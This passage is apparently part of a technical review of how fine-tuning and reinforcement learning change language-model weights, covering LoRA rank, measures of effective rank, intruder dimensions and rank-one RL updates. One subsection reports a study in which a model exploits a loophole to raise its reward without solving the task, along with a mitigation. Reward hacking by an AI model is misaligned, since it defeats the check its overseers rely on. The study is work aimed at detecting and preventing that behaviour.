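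A low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply a low rank, because an update that needs few trained numbers can still use many directions of a weight matrix. Even if d is 1, the single trained number multiplies a random vector with one entry per model parameter. This adds a random matrix, which generally has full rank, to every weight matrix.

The result nevertheless inspired Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, to propose that updates have a low "intrinsic rank". Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update:

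W + ΔW = W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the update ΔW has rank at most r. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, r = 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) notes that the sum W + ΔW may still have full rank.

Rank-1 updates to two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, gave 73.4% accuracy at turning questions into database queries. Rank-64 updates gave 73.5%, and full fine-tuning gave 73.8%. When Hu and colleagues compared updates of rank 8 and rank 64, only the strongest direction overlapped substantially, and they suspected that the others were mostly noise accumulated during training. A very low rank can therefore be enough for some tasks, but they didn't expect it to be enough for others, such as adapting a model to a language that was not in its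 pretraining data.

### What training finds without a limit

The rank LoRA needs evidently depends on how much there is to learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tried harder tasks, training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. With LoRA at rank 256, the model solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems after all 20 billion tokens. Full fine-tuning reached about the same score (21.8%) after 4 billion tokens and later reached 26.3%. The gap closed when they trained on about 100,000 programming questions with answers. Rank 256 reached 49.8% and full fine-tuning 49.7%, although rank 16 reached only 35.8% after four passes through the data.

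They also took the SVD of the updates that full fine-tuning produced on the code. Capturing 90% of an update's energy took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA rank. This was already true after 0.25 billion tokens, and the number of directions grew with further training. MLP matrices needed more directions than attention matrices. In one attention matrix, the update's spectrum was shaped much like that of the pretrained weights, which needed about 2,000 of 4,096 directions to reach 90%. Adding faint random noise to a weight matrix gave a similar spectrum to fine-tuning it.

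Ordinary training on a lot of data therefore doesn't produce a low-rank update, at least by this measure. Biderman and colleagues note that a low-rank solution may still exist, and that they analysed only this kind of continued pretraining. Shorter instruction training might give lower ranks.

### Five measures of rank

Real updates nearly always have full rank in the strict sense, because no singular value is exactly zero. Researchers use softer measures, which can disagree badly. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of an update, and let

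pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ² and qᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

so pᵢ is the share of the energy in direction i. The table defines five measures and applies them to a made-up spectrum of 100 singular values, in which the first is 10 and the other 99 are 1.

| Measure | Definition | Value for the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01σ₁ | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | 88 |
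| 90% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ² | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 2.0 |

The threshold count is 100 because every singular value is more than 1% of the largest. For the stable rank, the total energy is 10² + 99 = 199, of which the first direction has 100, and 199/100 is about 2. A paper that reported only the first number would call this update full-rank, and one that reported only the last would say that it has about two directions. (The effective rank here uses shares of the singular values. Li and colleagues' measure for activations used shares of the variance, which gives more weight to the strong directions.)

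The numbers also need a reference point. A random matrix with m rows, n columns and entries of standard deviation s has an energy of about s²mn. Its largest singular value is close to the upper limit given earlier, s(√m + √n), so its stable rank is about

mn / (√m + √n)²

A square matrix of pure noise has a stable rank of about a quarter of its full rank. A stable rank of 1,000 in a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns is therefore not evidence of concentration.

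### Fine-tuning updates compared with noise

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, applied all five measures to updates and to noise. Altaf fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on 10,000 instructions with answers, and also trained them on equal numbers of tokens from Wikipedia, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the word order scrambled. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives the average of each measure for Qwen as a percentage of full rank.

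| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank | Energy in top direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction update | 97.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 38.1 | 9.7 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia update | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 4.0% |
| Code update | 97.5 | 81.7 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 3.8% |
| Scrambled-text update | 94.1 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 4.2 | 9.0% |
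| Pretrained weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 53.7 | 17.8 | 2.2% |
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 43.6 | 0.6% |

The instruction update has nearly the same threshold count as noise (97.3% against 99.6%), but the stable rank of noise is 4.5 times as high. The two measures differ because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones that together hold most of the energy. The update's stable rank stays far below that of noise even when the top direction is left out, so the strong part is more than a single outlier. Updates were even more concentrated in SmolLM2, where noise had a stable rank 10 to 17 times as high as the updates for the three kinds of normal text.

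This also explains Biderman and colleagues' conclusion. The 90% energy rank mostly counts directions in the tail, and the spectrum of the whole fine-tuned matrix mostly reflects the pretrained weights, so neither is well suited to detecting a few strong directions in the update.

The pattern held for thirteen pairs of published models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their threshold counts were 91–99% of full rank, and their stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise.

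### Concentration is not a sign of meaningful learning

The most concentrated update in both models came from training on the scrambled text, which contains little information beyond how often words occur. In SmolLM2, one direction held 21% of the update's energy on average. Altaf doesn't know why. One natural guess is that every token in scrambled text pushes the output the same way, towards common words. In Qwen's late layers, the top directions of the scrambled-text update correlated with word frequency (0.33 on average), but so did those of the instruction update (0.25) and the code update (0.19), so this can't be the whole explanation.

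Training on preferences gave a similar result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Altaf ran it once normally and once with the two answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, which leaves no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is about chance. The stable ranks of their updates were almost the same, at 5.3% and 5.5% of full rank.

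The data affects the directions of an update more than its shape. The subspaces spanned by the 16 strongest output directions overlapped by 32% between two instruction runs on Qwen with different random seeds and samples, and by 20–22% between runs on different kinds of data, compared with 4% for random directions. So some strong directions recur whatever the training text, as expected if updates inherit the dominant directions of activations. However, the overlap between different kinds of data was smaller on the input side, where that inheritance is most direct, so some of the common directions probably have another source.

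Another experiment shows that a spectrum is a poor guide to what an update does. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, barely changes the effective rank of the weights, and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf tested the argument by adding random updates to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, each the same size as the real post-training update.

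| Model | Change in effective rank of weights | Accuracy on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | none | 59.5% |
| Base plus random update | 0.50% | 4.1% |
| Base plus random directions with the real singular values | 0.48% | 5.8% |
| Base plus real update (the released assistant) | 0.13% | 64.5% |

Effective rank can stay almost unchanged whether an update produces a working assistant or a ruined model. The third row shows this most clearly, because its update has exactly the same spectrum as the real one and differs only in its directions. Measuring perplexity would not have revealed the damage either. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with a random update and to 50.1 with the real one, since an assistant no longer predicts plain web text well.

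### Do the strongest directions carry the effect?

The most direct way to test whether the weaker directions of an update matter is to shrink them and see what changes. Wu and colleagues had proposed shrinking every direction ranked below a cutoff set by the effective rank of ΔW. In Qwen3-0.6B, this cutoff leaves 83% of the directions unchanged, and these hold 98.9% of the energy. Altaf found that shrinking the remaining directions to a fifth of their size, or even deleting them, had no measurable effect on GSM8K performance.

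A more severe edit used the stable rank as the cutoff, keeping roughly the top eighth of the directions and 41% of the energy. Deleting the rest lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 59.3% on 300 GSM8K problems. The base model already solves 59.5% of the problems when shown worked examples, so we can't tell from the score how much of the update's effect the strong directions preserved.

Selecting directions by strength worked no better than treating them all alike. Shrinking the whole update to about three-quarters of its size raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, more than either edit of the tail. The same shrinking probably lowered accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions (by 3.1 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero).

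Work on compressing updates, which Altaf reviews, also suggests that the tail matters somewhat. Work on one method found that simply keeping only the top directions hurts performance. Another method kept only the sign of each entry and one scale per matrix, with little loss. The best reading for now is that only the very weakest directions can be dropped, and the broad middle of the spectrum is needed.

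### Rounding and mismatched checkpoints

A measured update can be partly or wholly an artefact of how a computer stores numbers. Most published models use a format called bf16, which keeps 8 significant binary digits. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and Altaf used a learning rate of 0.00002. If the weights themselves are stored in bf16, a step this small rounds back to the old value every time. In a first round of runs, where the weights were mistakenly kept in bf16, 77–98% of them never changed.

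Rounding can also add weak directions to an update, because it introduces a small, noise-like error in each weight. A threshold count may include these directions. This matters most when the real update is tiny. In the preference-training and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 2 1B, 39% and 52% of the update's entries were exactly zero, and only 13% and 3% of the directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. A rank for either stage is therefore not very informative unless the measure largely ignores the weakest directions.

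Comparing the wrong pair of models can also mislead. The weights of OLMo 2 1B's instruction-trained checkpoint and its obvious base had a cosine similarity of 0.00, which showed that the base was not its parent. The real parent was a checkpoint published on a separate branch. Yet the difference between the unrelated models had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, close to the 8.0% of the true update. Rank measures would therefore not have revealed the mistake, but cosine similarity does, and it takes very little compute.

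### New strong directions from LoRA

Limiting an update's rank concentrates its energy in fewer directions. Suppose an update has an energy, or sum of squared singular values, of 100. A rank-one update has a single singular value of 10, while an update spread evenly over 100 directions has 100 singular values of 1. If the largest singular value of W is 5 and the update's directions are unrelated to W's, the rank-one update becomes the strongest direction of the new matrix, while the spread-out update hardly changes the largest singular values.

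Hu and colleagues saw a sign of this in GPT-3, where one rank-4 LoRA update greatly strengthened directions that were weak in the pretrained matrix. Measured by the square root of the energy, the update had a size of 6.91. The pretrained matrix had a size of only 0.32 along the same directions, compared with 21.67 along its own four strongest directions.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) calls such directions intruder dimensions. It defines them as singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the pretrained matrix is below a chosen threshold. An intruder dimension can still lie in the space spanned by the pretrained singular vectors, since an even mixture of thousands of them has a low similarity with each. In Llama 2 7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions at ranks up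 to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 when trained on mathematics with its usual scaling.

These directions are linked to forgetting, meaning the loss of abilities unrelated to the new task. In RoBERTa models trained with LoRA at various learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text, but no clear relation to accuracy on the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues then shrank the top intruder dimension in each matrix. In a Llama 2 model trained with LoRA on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the task by 0.1%. Shrinking pretrained directions of similar strength increased the loss on pretraining text.

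So an update's strongest direction can cause much of its damage and contribute little to what it was meant to teach. This is good evidence that a direction's strength doesn't measure its usefulness, but the evidence is limited to LoRA. We also don't know why these directions do harm. They may coincide with directions that many activations share, which would give them large effects on unrelated inputs, but the study compared weights only with other weights, not with activations.

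Despite this, LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. After Biderman and colleagues trained models on the 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on three tests of common sense and science, while the model trained with LoRA at rank 256 averaged 61.7%. After training on mathematics, the two scores were nearly equal. But Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot more at high learning rates. When they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, each task added its own intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

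### Nearly uniform scaling

Full fine-tuning leaves the spectrum of the weights looking much the same, and He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, describe the small change as a simple law. If the pretrained matrix is W = UΣVᵀ, the matrix after post-training is approximately

(UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

All the main singular values grow or shrink by about the same factor α, and the input and output directions rotate together by the same Q. He and Cao tested the scaling on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model by replacing the instruction-trained version's singular values with scaled values from the base model. Its GSM8K score barely changed, from 85.1% to 85.6%. The score fell to zero when they used singular values from another pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and also when they undid the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices.

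These results are less surprising than they look, because almost any small update would produce them. A small update can't move the large singular values far, so their ratios all stay near one. The shared rotation follows from similar algebra. Write E = UᵀΔWV. To first order, the rotations of the output and input directions i and j differ by

(Eᵢⱼ − Eⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ)

and their average is

(Eᵢⱼ + Eⱼᵢ) / 2(σⱼ − σᵢ)

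The difference is small whenever the update is small, but the average can still be large if two singular values are nearly equal, as neighbours in a long spectrum usually are. Their singular vectors can swap or mix with hardly any change to the matrix, as long as the left and right vectors mix in the same way. Undoing the mixing on only one side pairs inputs with the wrong outputs, so the model fails.

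The comparison with another pretrained model can't rule this out. According to Altaf, the mathematics model differs from Qwen2.5-1.5B by an update 1.56 times the size of the weights, far larger than the 1–13% typical of instruction training. A random update of the same size as the real one would be a fairer control. The law is still somewhat informative, because it doesn't hold for every model. In models trained to write long chains of reasoning, the attention output matrices scaled up more than the rest.

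By contrast, *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions increased the top singular values and hardly changed the others. The top singular vectors became nearly orthogonal to the original ones, while the lower ones still matched. But the paper compared vectors by rank, so two directions that had swapped places would look new. Shuttleworth and colleagues instead searched the whole spectrum for each vector's best match, and found that full fine-tuning of Llama 2 largely preserved the top directions.

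### Overwriting one fact or many

Instruction training and code are very different from correcting a single fact. The closest controlled test is *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026), which trained a 31-million-parameter Pythia model entirely on artificial facts. Each fact linked a subject to an object, such as a person to an employer, through one of six relations. The model learned 120,000 subjects with about 95% accuracy. The researchers then overwrote some of the facts with full fine-tuning, mixing in other facts that the model was supposed to keep.

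When they overwrote one fact, fewer than 40 of the 256 possible directions (under 16%) held 95% of the update, and the MLP matrices needed the fewest. By comparison, the random matrices in Altaf's study needed about 72% of their directions to hold even 90% of the energy. Unconstrained training seems to find a fairly low-rank update when there is only one thing to change. The update had a rank above one, unlike a gradient step on a single token, because the training data also contained hundreds of examples of facts to preserve.

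With ten facts, the rank was much higher, particularly in the first MLP matrices of the early layers and in the second MLP matrices throughout. This happened even when all ten facts had the same old object and the same new one. Remapping a whole relation to a single object had the same effect. The number of facts may not be the only cause, because the data for ten edits combined ten single-edit sets, so the model also trained for about ten times as long. Biderman and colleagues found that rank grows with training.

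The high rank was also unnecessary. LoRA could make ten identical edits at rank 32 and ten different ones at rank 64. When Iofinova and Alistarh let full fine-tuning change only some of the layers, the rank of the larger edits fell, sometimes tenfold, and the edits could still succeed. They conclude that the rank of an unconstrained update is a poor guide to the rank an edit needs.

A lower rank was also sometimes better. For ten different edits, the model kept more of its other facts at rank 64 than at higher ranks. In another version of the data, a subject's object for the first relation determined its object for the second. Training the model to forget the first relation with low-rank updates often removed the second too, but full fine-tuning left it almost intact. The extra freedom of full fine-tuning seems to have let it change the answers to one kind of question without removing the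 information behind them. In the original data, forgetting a whole relation lowered accuracy on the remaining facts to 70–80%.

We can use simple algebra to estimate how the spectrum should change as facts accumulate. Fifty facts of the same form, with activations like those of facts A and B in the three-dimensional example, would each have a shared coordinate of 10 and a private coordinate of 1. If their output gradients are orthogonal and of length one, the combined gradient has one singular value of √5001, or about 71, and 49 singular values of 1. The threshold count is 50 and the stable rank is 1.01.

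Real updates are much less extreme, but they have the same general shape, with one or a few strong directions and many weaker ones. In this example, the strongest direction represents only what the fifty facts have in common, and the weaker ones distinguish them. Keeping only the strongest direction would push the model towards the same blend of fifty answers, whichever of the fifty questions someone asked.

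## How concentrated reinforcement learning updates are

A direction that affects every question in the same way, like the strongest one in the fifty-fact example, can't teach separate facts, but it could teach a habit that helps with every question, such as checking a calculation before answering. Reinforcement learning may mostly teach such habits. Several recent studies report that the strongest direction in each weight matrix can reproduce nearly all of the improvement, though the evidence is weaker than their headline figures suggest.

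### Training on checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. GRPO, a popular algorithm, compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the average reward r̄ for the same problem. Leaving out some refinements, a step changes a weight matrix in proportion to

Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) Σₜ gᵢₜaᵢₜᵀ

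where aᵢₜ is the activation at token t of answer i, and gᵢₜ is the derivative of that answer's log-probability with respect to the matrix's output at that token. As in supervised training, the input side of the update is a weighted sum of activations, but here the weights given to the answers add up to zero. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Anything that all eight contribute equally cancels out. If all eight are correct, or all are wrong, the problem has no effect.

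The updates are small for other reasons too. The model trains on text it wrote itself, to which it already assigns a fairly high probability. Most algorithms limit how far one step can move the probabilities, and some penalise any departure from the starting model. Researchers choose low learning rates. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a learning rate of 0.000001 for reinforcement learning and ten times that for supervised fine-tuning.

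### One direction per matrix

Cai and colleagues took the SVD of each matrix's update, kept only the strongest piece, enlarged it to the size of the whole update, and added it to the base model:

W + α σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, with α = ‖ΔW‖ / σ₁

On average, these rank-one models had 99.17% of the reasoning accuracy of the fully trained ones. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning, or by distillation on a stronger model's answers, lost nearly all their accuracy when their updates were reduced to rank one.

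The study's abstract mentions 8 models and 7 algorithms, but its introduction mentions 13 models and 10 algorithms. The larger figures probably include experiments added later. The ten training methods in its appendix include supervised fine-tuning, preference training and two kinds of distillation, so they are not all reinforcement learning.

The paper calls ‖ΔW‖ the "L2 norm", which for a matrix often means the largest singular value, but then α would always be 1 and nothing would be enlarged. It must mean the square root of the energy. A follow-up by Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, states this explicitly. The table shows the results for five training methods, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The values in the energy column are approximate because they are squares of the share of the update's size that Cai and colleagues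 report for the top direction.

| Training method | Average size of update | Energy in top direction | Accuracy with top direction only, relative to full update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation on a teacher's answers | 21.24 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 1.1% | 56.4% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.79 | 1.3% | 62.3% |
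| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 3.7% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning produced the most concentrated update, but about 96% of its energy still lay outside the top direction. The test compensated by multiplying that direction by about five. Accuracy peaked at a multiplier of around 3.6, and Ye and colleagues say the direction would be too small to have an effect without amplification. The experiment therefore shows that the amplified top direction can reproduce the improvement, but not that it produces the improvement in the trained model, where it is several times weaker. Cai and colleagues also tested other strong directions one at a time, and several raised accuracy substantially, so the top direction may not be necessary. Deleting it from the update and keeping the rest would test this directly.

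The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because accuracy in the table always falls as the size of the update grows. The supervised update was about 1,000 times as large as the reinforcement learning update, and the test applied its full size along one direction of each matrix. The base model, Qwen3-8B, can solve about 74% of the MATH competition problems without further training, so a relative accuracy of 2.5% means that the edit broke the model. A fairer comparison would shrink the supervised piece to the size of the reinforcement learning one.

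In the supervised case, keeping the strongest 90% of the directions left only 47% of the accuracy. This result is harder to dismiss than the others because keeping that many directions requires almost no enlargement. It conflicts with Altaf's finding that deleting the weakest 17% of the directions in a smaller Qwen model's post-training update did no measurable harm, and neither study explains the difference.

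### Accuracy and gain

Cai and colleagues score a rank-one model by dividing its accuracy by that of the fully trained model. This ratio doesn't subtract the base model's accuracy, so a model that had learned nothing would still get a high score.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed to correct this. On MATH, Qwen3-8B scored 73.9% before reinforcement learning and 88.5% after it, so the untrained model would already have a relative accuracy of 84%. A model with a relative accuracy of 99.17% therefore has 95% of the gain from training, so the main result holds up fairly well.

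The correction makes a bigger difference for AlphaRL, which predicts the final rank-one update from early checkpoints. Cai and colleagues, who developed the method, report that it can retain over 96% of the final performance. When Wei and colleagues ran AlphaRL on three models, it reached 94% to 96% of the fully trained models' accuracy on MATH, but only 76% to 82% of the gain from training.

### Nearly linear growth

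Cai and colleagues also claim that the top direction changes almost linearly during training. They tested this by using the output vector u₁ from each checkpoint to predict that checkpoint's accuracy. The fit had an average R² of 0.914, where 1 is perfect. This is a weak test, because a vector with thousands of entries can nearly always be made to fit a few dozen accuracies, and they measured the fit on the same checkpoints they used to make it.

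Wei and colleagues tested growth over time more directly. They saved the weights at each of 500 training steps, wrote each matrix's update as a vector, and found the single direction that best described the sequence of updates. For most matrices, the distance along this direction grew almost linearly, with an R² above 0.98. Like Cai and colleagues, they call their result "rank-1", but they mean a single direction in weight space. That direction corresponds to a matrix that can have any rank, so their finding differs from that of Cai and colleagues.

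An R² of 0.98 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a random walk would give one nearly as high. If training took independent random steps in a space of very many dimensions, the best single direction would still hold about 81% of the path's energy. The distance along that direction would follow a quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.96.

The better evidence is that the training path can be extrapolated. Wei and colleagues predicted the final weights of three models from the first 15% to 20% of the training steps. The predicted models scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4% on MATH, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% for the fully trained ones. Extrapolating a random walk wouldn't produce this. But extending a straight line through two checkpoints, without SVD, achieved 87% to 95% of the gain, so most of the success comes from the path being nearly straight.

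The updates seem to become more concentrated as training continues. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the rank-one model did slightly worse than the full model early in training and caught up later. *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that the gradients also become more concentrated in their leading singular components.

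### Where the updates lie relative to the old weights

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning updates avoid the strong singular directions of the pretrained weight matrix, while supervised fine-tuning targets them.

This is compatible with rank-one dominance, because the rank of an update does not determine its position relative to the weight matrix W. Take W = diag(10, 1, 1, 1), where the first diagonal entry corresponds to the strong direction. The updates diag(0, 0, 0, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 0, 0, 0) both have rank one, but only the second changes W along its strong direction. The update diag(0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has rank three and also leaves that direction unchanged.

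Zhu and colleagues explain the position with three "gates":

1. **A limit on each step.** For a small change Δ to the weights, the change in the model's output probabilities, measured by the KL divergence, is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information. If a step can't exceed a divergence of K, it can move at most √(2K/μ) along a direction with curvature μ.
2. **The model's geometry.** Pretraining leaves some directions with high curvature and others with low curvature. If one has a curvature of 100 and the other 1, the limit allows ten times as much movement along the second. Zhu and colleagues argue that this steers updates away from the strong directions of W, which they expect to have high curvature.
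3. **Numerical precision.** Rounding in bf16 hides small changes, especially to large weights.

The first two gates don't establish everything the theory needs. They limit how far a step can go in each direction, but the gradient determines where the step points. Supervised training with a low learning rate also takes small steps, so a limit on step size can't by itself explain why reinforcement learning and supervised training would change the weights in different directions.

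Some of the evidence also has simpler explanations. After reinforcement learning, 36% to 92% of stored weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues treat this difference as a by-product of numerical precision, and most of it disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They also found that the strong singular directions of W rotated much less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. But, as with He and Cao's scaling law, a random update of the same size might give the same result, because Zhu and colleagues' theorem bounds the rotation by the size of the update divided by the gap between singular values.

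The researchers then checked how often the changes fell on each matrix's "principal weights", the largest entries when the matrix is rebuilt from only its strong singular directions. Weights of this kind were the ones that proved so sensitive to noise in Llama 2. Reinforcement learning changed them less often than expected by chance, and changed small weights more often. This fits the theory, but rounding alone would produce the same pattern, because principal weights tend to be large.

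Five training runs started from the same model and used different data and algorithms, but changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between pairs of runs was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. To test whether the pretrained geometry was the cause, Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered the weight matrices in two layers without changing what the model computed. In those layers, the overlap with a normal run fell to the level expected by chance. But reordering a matrix also moves its weights to new positions, so a weight-by-weight comparison would show less overlap even if training had changed the layer's function in the same way.

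Zhu and colleagues' training experiments are more convincing because they change the update itself. Training only the principal half of the weights gave the slowest progress. Training only the small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed ordinary training and reached similar accuracy. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the strong singular directions, did no better than plain LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. Reinforcement learning apparently works better when it avoids the principal weights, at least with these methods. It is still unclear whether curvature is the reason, because the experiments used principal weights as a stand-in for curvature instead of measuring it.

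### What the top direction leaves out

If the top direction carries the improvement in reasoning, the rest of the update might be noise. Ye and colleagues tested this by pausing GRPO every ten steps, replacing the whole update so far with its component along the top direction, and resuming training. They trained a Qwen model on number puzzles and a Llama model on grade-school mathematics. Compared with normal training, rewards on the training problems were clearly lower, but accuracy on new problems was only slightly lower.

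Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting. On their account, the weaker directions raise the reward on training problems without helping the model solve new ones. That is plausible, but the repeated interruptions could also lower the training reward.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve general knowledge and safety. They kept only the enlarged top direction of each update in several finished models. In the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about 3 percentage points, and scores on a safety test fell by about 4.

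The scores of one model suggest a different reading.

| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Safety test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-trained model | 74.6 | 45.0 | 78.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.3 | 52.9 | 77.4 |
| Top direction only, enlarged | 71.2 | 49.6 | 73.2 |

If the first row is the starting model, the rank-one version scores worse on MMLU and safety than the model did before training. The starting model also lacks the discarded directions, so their absence can't explain the drop. Amplifying one direction several times probably disturbed unrelated inputs, while the full update did less harm by spreading the same energy across more directions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test that requires more reasoning, the rank-one version reached 94% of the full model's accuracy but kept only 58% of the gain.

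### Drift when a model exploits its reward

A model can also raise its reward without solving the task, by exploiting a flaw in how the task is set or checked. To look for signs of this in the update, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, once normally and once with an exploitable loophole in the prompts. They then compared each update's top output direction at steps 20 and 80. The average cosine similarity was about 0.8 in the normal run and roughly 0.2 lower in the loophole run, where some layers were below 0.1.

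With the loophole, the measured reward approached its maximum within about 50 steps, between the two checkpoints, so the drift probably reflects the model learning a second behaviour on top of the first. A legitimate change of strategy might look the same, so drift alone wouldn't be a reliable sign that a model is exploiting a loophole. Even the clean run's update direction turned by about 37 degrees between the checkpoints, which also limits how literally one can take the claim of linear growth.

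Deng and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift. They trained the model briefly on clean examples, found the strongest output directions of that update, and restricted reinforcement learning to them. After two passes through the data, the model trained without restrictions had a true reward of zero, while the restricted versions kept between 0.51 and 0.53. The result is promising but preliminary, and it comes from one small model. The study also didn't compare these directions with random ones, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the choice of directions and how much from restricting training at all.

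### One bit per answer

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, argues that a few directions may be enough because reinforcement learning provides little information. Supervised training provides information with every token of an example, whereas reinforcement learning gives a whole answer of thousands of tokens a single reward, which carries at most one bit if the answer can only be right or wrong. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 3 million trainable numbers, more than enough to store that information. In tests on mathematics, rank-one LoRA matched full training.

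The argument explains why a small update can be enough, but not why unrestricted training produces a concentrated one, because a few bits can be spread over every direction of a matrix. Ye and colleagues suggest that the concentration comes from the outer products in the gradient, since each token contributes a rank-one matrix. But tokens also contribute rank-one matrices in supervised training, and the sum of many such matrices can have any rank.

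Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found that the 320,000-bit limit is far above what some tasks need. Their method, TinyLoRA, mixes the two strongest singular directions of each pretrained matrix. A handful of trained numbers, shared between matrices, set the mixture:

W + UΣ(Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V contain the top two singular directions and values of W, the Pᵢ are fixed random matrices, and training changes only the numbers vᵢ. Training 13 of these numbers (208 bits in total) raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

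TinyLoRA's updates lie entirely within the strong directions that Zhu and colleagues say reinforcement learning avoids. The two results are compatible if unrestricted training merely tends to change other directions, but TinyLoRA rules out the stronger claim that strong directions are unsuitable for reinforcement learning.

The gain on GSM8K may come largely from formatting. In a different evaluation in the same paper, the Qwen model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and 91.8% after training 13 numbers. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the model scored 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from training all of them.

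### Was the ability already there?

A method for solving mathematics problems needs far more than 208 bits, so the base model must already have held most of what it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training mainly changed the style, for example by making answers longer. Cai and colleagues tested this more directly. They gave the base model the first 20 tokens of a rank-one model's answers and let it continue, and it did nearly as well as the fully trained model. Starting the answer differently, with "Alright" or a restatement of the problem, was often enough. Li and colleagues' results with repeated attempts also suggest that training makes existing solutions more likely.

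This explanation fits some models better than others. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining may have included problems similar to those in the test. If so, part of its apparent latent reasoning ability would be familiarity with those problems. Thinking Machines chose Llama for its main experiments for this reason. Another limitation is that Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics.

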